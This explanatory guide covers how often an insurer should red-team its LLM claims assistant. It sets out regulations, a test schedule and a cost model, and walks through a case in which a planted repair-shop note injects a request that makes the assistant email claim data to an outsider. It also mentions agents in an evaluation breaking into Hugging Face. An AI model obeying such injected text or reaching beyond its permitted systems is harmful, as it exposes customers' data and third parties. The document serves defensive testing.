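The US government has no finished standard for this. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to LLM assistants and agents. So far it has published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which is a different use. When NIST announced the project, it said companies could use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

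In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), six cyber agencies from five countries tell organisations to establish ongoing visibility and assurance. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the document's recommendations on testing and red-teaming are for developers and vendors. An insurer that builds its own assistant should therefore treat them as applying to it.

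### Which rules are binding

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The insurer rents its model, so any such duty falls on its supplier.

The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk uses. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these rules cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and a July 2026 amendment postponed most of them until 2 December 2027. An assistant that handles claims for broken windows probably isn't covered, but the insurer should ask a lawyer before the assistant does anything that affects premiums. The assistant already has to tell customers that they are talking to an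 AI.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a broader EU law, may matter more. Since January 2025 it has required most insurers to test the IT systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The insurer has to decide whether the claims assistant supports such a function. Even if it does, a guardrail that fails unnoticed could stay broken for months between yearly tests.

According to Tam's *United States*, new US duties fall mainly on developers of the most advanced models. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Federal policy has relied largely on voluntary measures.

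Australia has the most useful rule for an insurer. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) binds the banks and insurers that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises. It sets no interval, but it lists what the nature and frequency of testing must reflect:

- how fast vulnerabilities and threats change
- how critical and sensitive the system is
- what an incident would cause
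- how exposed the system is to places where the company can't enforce its own policies
- how much and how often the system changes

The standard also requires independent testers, a yearly review of the testing programme and a yearly test of incident response plans. According to APRA's accompanying guide, which the software company Cloudaware reproduces, companies would test enough of their controls at least annually, and would typically test year-round those exposed to untrusted environments. A public website chat is such an environment.

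HWL Ebsworth's *Not so fast* (2026) confirms that these existing standards cover AI services. APRA (2026) studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees and reported gaps in how they test AI security. It also found that they relied on point-in-time checks, which it considers ill suited to models whose behaviour changes. CPS 234 doesn't bind an insurer in Europe, but it is a good template because it requires the company to justify its testing interval.

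### A schedule for the claims assistant

The schedule below applies once the insurer has fixed the faults in its nine routes and added the payment check. The intervals and pass rules are examples.

| Trigger or interval | Target | Method | Attempts | Pass rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change to the model, prompt, search or guardrails | Whole assistant, on a copy | Fixed attack set and recent harmless messages | 300 attacks, 600 harmless messages | No improper refund or misdirected email, at most 15 harmless messages blocked | Head of the chat team |
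| Every change to a tool or its permissions | The three tools | Direct calls without the model | 40 forbidden calls, 20 permitted ones | The tool rejects all 40 and accepts all 20 | Head of claims systems |
| Daily | Every guardrail on every route, live | Known-positive checks | 3 on each of nine routes | Forbidden items stopped, harmless item accepted, all three in the log | Head of the chat team |
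| Daily | Logging | Compare model calls with guardrail records, and refunds with payments owed | All of the day's records | No unexplained difference | Head of security operations |
| Monthly | Knowledge base | Permission test and planted documents | 50 permission questions, 6 documents, 200 ordinary questions | No forbidden passage retrieved, no planted claim endorsed | Head of claims systems |
| Monthly | Alerts | Unannounced attack at a random hour | 1 | Someone responds within 30 minutes and names the route | Head of security operations |
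| Quarterly | Whole assistant, on a copy | Automated attacker | 20 campaigns of up to 500 tries | No improper refund or misdirected email | Independent testers |
| Quarterly | Route list and attack set | Rebuild the list from code and bills, then two days of manual attacks with a claims adjuster | 2 days | Every new route has a test and an owner | Independent testers |
| Yearly | Incident response | Exercise that starts with a planted invoice | Half a day | Refund and email tools off within an hour, all affected claims listed | Chief risk officer |
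| Yearly | The schedule itself | Faults planted by auditors in the copy | 10 faults | The scheduled tests find all 10 | Internal audit |

The daily check sends each route a blocked word or a request for a forbidden action (such as an undeserved refund), a mild sample attack and a harmless item. A vendor's change notice also counts as a change, as does an alarm from a program that watches for silent model changes.

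The limit of 15 blocked messages, unlike the payment check, allows for chance. A filter that wrongly blocks 1.5% of messages would block 9 of 600 on average, and more than 15 only about 2% of the time. If the limit were 9, a normal release would fail about four times in ten, and the team would soon ignore the result.

Most schedules leave out alerts and incident response. Microsoft's benchmark covers alerts, with the example of a logistics company that runs monthly attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them. For response exercises, companies following APRA's guide should define in advance what counts as success and what would require a retest, according to Cloudaware. The insurer's exercise should therefore end with somebody switching off a tool on the copy, because discussing who would do it won't reveal that the only person with the password is unavailable.

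### How risk and rate of change set the interval

A more frequent test costs more to run but shortens the time that a fault goes unnoticed. Let c be the cost of one run, λ the number of new faults a year that the test can find, and L the yearly loss if a fault were never found. With a test every T years, a fault lasts half an interval on average, so:

yearly cost = c ÷ T + λ × (T ÷ 2) × L

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c ÷ T² + λL ÷ 2, is zero:

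T = √(2c ÷ (λL))

The table applies the formula to invented figures. To get L, multiply the loss per day by 365.

| Test | Cost per run | New faults a year | Loss per day | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated known-positive check | 1 euro | 2 | 1,000 euros | 0.6 days |
| Manual attacks, high stakes | 4,000 euros | 0.5 | 1,000 euros | 76 days |
| Manual attacks, lower stakes | 4,000 euros | 0.5 | 200 euros | 171 days |

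The last two intervals are close to Microsoft's three and six months. The similarity shows what a company might have to believe for Microsoft's intervals to make sense, but it is not evidence for them, because different inputs would change the results.

Because of the square root, the interval only halves when the loss or the fault rate rises fourfold. Doubling or halving the cheapest interval raises the yearly cost by only 25%. An insurer that can guess its fault rate to within a factor of four will therefore choose a reasonable interval, if it can express the loss in money. It can't easily do that for leaked medical details, so in that case it should choose the shortest interval it can afford.

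### What to cut on a small budget

The insurer should cut the quarterly automated attacker first. Its 10,000 tries cost about 200 euros at a hypothetical 2 cents each, but somebody then has to spend days reading the results. Next, the insurer can reduce the planted-document test to once a quarter and the manual attacks to two days a year. It should cut the daily checks and the direct tool calls last, because they cost almost nothing to run once a developer has written them.

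The team can also save effort by matching its response to the type of change. NHI Management Group points out that a cosmetic interface change doesn't merit the same response as a new tool permission, a different document source or a model upgrade.

Limiting the damage an attack can do may cost less than testing for the attack. If the insurer lowers the refund limit from 200 to 50 euros and attackers obtain the same number of refunds, L falls to a quarter of its previous value and the cheapest interval doubles. If the insurer removes the email tool, it no longer needs to schedule tests of that tool.

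### Rules of engagement

The tool tests already need a list of test accounts, forbidden actions and stop conditions. Before the first scheduled run, the team should add the testers' names and the dates to that list, and someone with authority over the assistant should sign it. The insurer can't give permission on behalf of the model provider, the cloud host or the mail service. Each has its own terms on security testing, and the team should ask for written consent where those terms are unclear. A test may still trigger a provider's abuse detection, as Irarrázaval found when Google suspended the mail account of the test assistant Fiu.

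Microsoft's page on cadence describes tests in controlled environments that don't affect users, while its benchmark also calls for continuous testing in production. The insurer can follow both by splitting the tests according to what could go wrong. Attacks that might move money or reveal data should run on a copy of the system with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production, as OWASP AI Exchange advises. Known-positive checks should run on the live system, using invented customers whose bank accounts the insurer owns, so that if a check fails, any payment goes to the insurer.

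Testers should not put real customers' details into attacks, especially when an outside service writes or grades the attacks. The logs need a deletion date because they contain any data the attacks extracted.

A run should stop at once if any of these things happens:

- Money leaves a real account, or an email reaches a real person outside the test.
- A reply contains a real customer's data.
- The assistant or the attacking program contacts an address outside the agreed list.
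- Spending exceeds the budget.
- The logs show an attack by somebody else.

Automated attackers make the list of permitted addresses especially important. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act made this incident reportable, so a test can itself have legal consequences. The insurer's attacking program will be far less capable, but a firewall rule that confines it to the test copy takes minutes to write.

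### One failure from start to finish

Suppose on 9 March 2027 the monthly knowledge-base run finds a failure. A planted note from a repair shop contains a request for a copy of the claim summary, and when a test customer asks an innocent question, the assistant emails the summary to a test mailbox. The payment check can't stop the email because no money moves. The insurer had planned to restrict the email tool's recipients but had put it off. The figures in this example are invented.

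To reproduce the failure, the tester replays the attack 50 times, each in a new conversation. The email goes out 11 times, a rate of 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 35%. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting such a rate instead of a single pass or fail. The tester then removes one sentence of the note at a time to learn which part matters. Meanwhile, the security team searches six months of real outgoing mail for recipients who have nothing to do with the claim. If it found any, the failure would become an incident with legal reporting deadlines.

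OWASP AI Exchange suggests ranking an agent's failures by how much the agent can do without a person, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The assistant sends emails without anyone's approval, and they can't be recalled. Any of 600 repair shops could write the note. The head of claims systems ranks the failure as critical and switches off the email tool that afternoon. A success rate of 1% would not have changed either decision, since OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they are rare.

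**Fixing it at the right layer.** The team tries three fixes separately, replaying the attack and also 240 legitimate emails from the previous month:

| Fix | Attacks that worked, of 50 | Legitimate emails stopped, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Prompt-attack filter on repair shops' notes | 3 | 9 |
| Code that takes the recipient from the customer's file | 0 | 18 |

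The fall from 11 to 6 with the new instruction could easily be due to chance. The team chooses the code because a note can't change what the code does.

**Checking for new false positives.** All 18 stopped emails were estimates on their way to repair shops. The team restricts emails to shops to a fixed template containing only the job number and the approved estimate. Letting the assistant write to any approved shop without restricting the content would not be enough, because the shop that planted the note would be on that list and could still ask for other details from a customer's claim. With the template, 17 of the 18 emails go through, and a clerk handles the other.

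**Testing the fix.** By the rule of three, if an attack works 22% of the time, about 14 failed attempts in a row are enough to show that something has changed. An attack that worked 2% of the time would need about 150. The team replays the note 50 times without a success. It also tries 20 rewordings in three languages and plants the same request in a bounce message and a payment reference, in case the fix covers only the field where the tester found the problem. A tester, rather than the developer who wrote the fix, closes the finding.

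**Adding a regression test.** The fixed set now includes five versions of the attack and two harmless requests for an estimate that must still work. AWS advises recording each scenario's description, expected detection and success criteria. Filling in the expected detection reveals another gap, because no alert went off on 9 March. The security team adds an alert for any attempt to email an unknown address, and the next unannounced test will use it.

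The team replaced the register's claim that text in a repair shop's invoice cannot make the assistant call a tool. The team now knows this claim is false for notes and has no reason to trust it for invoices. The new entry is: "Text from a repair shop cannot make the assistant email anyone except the customer on the claim, or the shop by template." It cites the March results and expires on 12 April.

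**Accepting the remaining risk.** A planted note can still influence the wording of an email to the right customer, for example by adding a link to a fake payment page. Using templates for all emails would solve this, but the developers need until June. NHI Management Group would block a release until the team has fixed a known problem, compensated for it, or formally accepted it with an expiry date. The insurer compensates by using code to strip links from outgoing emails, and the head of claims systems accepts the remaining risk in writing until 30 June 2027. If the problem isn't fixed by then, the insurer switches the email tool off again.

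Under CPS 234, an Australian insurer would also have to tell its board or senior management about a weakness that it can't fix promptly. If the weakness were material, the insurer would have 10 business days to notify APRA.

### Does monitoring matter more?

The February 2026 position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* calls red-teaming "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory", meaning it happens only at intervals and covers only attacks that someone imagined beforehand. That is largely correct. If a new attack appears the day after a quarterly run, attackers have three months to use it before the next run, and that run may not test for it.

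Monitoring can catch the result of an attack that nobody anticipated. When the insurer compares each day's refunds with what it owed, it finds improper refunds no matter what caused the assistant to pay them. The paper proposes other signals, including unusual amounts in tool calls, important actions without approval, and actions that staff soon reverse.

The paper also acknowledges problems with monitoring. Strict rules flag legitimate requests and loose ones miss attacks, inspection by a language model slows the application, and customers of closed models can't see enough of the internals to audit them. The paper reports no experiment comparing monitoring with red-teaming, so it doesn't show which would catch more. Some of the monitoring it proposes is hard to distinguish from testing, such as planting a unique string in one customer's session at intervals and looking for it in other customers'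 replies.

How much the insurer should rely on testing rather than monitoring depends on whether it can reverse the harm. If attackers use a new trick to get 1,000 euros a day in refunds, a quarterly test would find it after about 45 days on average, with 45,000 euros lost, and only if the testers thought of the trick. The daily comparison would limit the loss to about 1,000 euros, so the insurer could reasonably run manual attacks on refunds less often. But if the assistant emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, an alert a minute later can't undo the harm, so the insurer has to find that weakness beforehand by testing.

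Like any guardrail, the daily comparison can stop working without anyone noticing, so the schedule includes tests of the logs and alerts.

### When the schedule becomes a ritual

A team can complete every scheduled run on time and still learn nothing. CPS 234 requires Australian banks and insurers to test their controls, but in the first round of assessments described in APRA's *Cyber security stocktake exposes gaps*, many testing programmes were incomplete, inconsistent or lacked independence, and the frequency of testing often didn't match the importance of the data. An internal schedule has less force than this legal duty, so it is unlikely to produce good tests by itself.

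Repeating the same attacks in every test can be worse than not testing, because the passing results can give false comfort. Before the first run, the register lists the assumption as untested and its owner worries about it. After a year of passing results against the same 300 attacks, nobody worries about it, even though the developers may have tuned the filter to those attacks.

The planted faults in the schedule guard against this. Once a year, internal audit secretly breaks ten things in the test copy. It might disconnect the phone app from the input filter, switch the staff portal from blocking to logging, or file a letter under the wrong customer. The auditors then check which faults the ordinary runs find. Finding all ten is only modest evidence that the tests work, since they could still miss up to 26% of such faults, at 95% confidence. A missed fault is more informative, because it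 identifies a check that would also have missed a real fault of the same kind.

The insurer should also count what the runs have led to, such as repaired faults, new settings and accepted risks. If a test has led to no changes for a year and finds nothing on a copy of the application with the guardrails off, the testers should replace it. When a run misses a fault that the auditors planted, the insurer should reopen every entry in the register that relies on that run.
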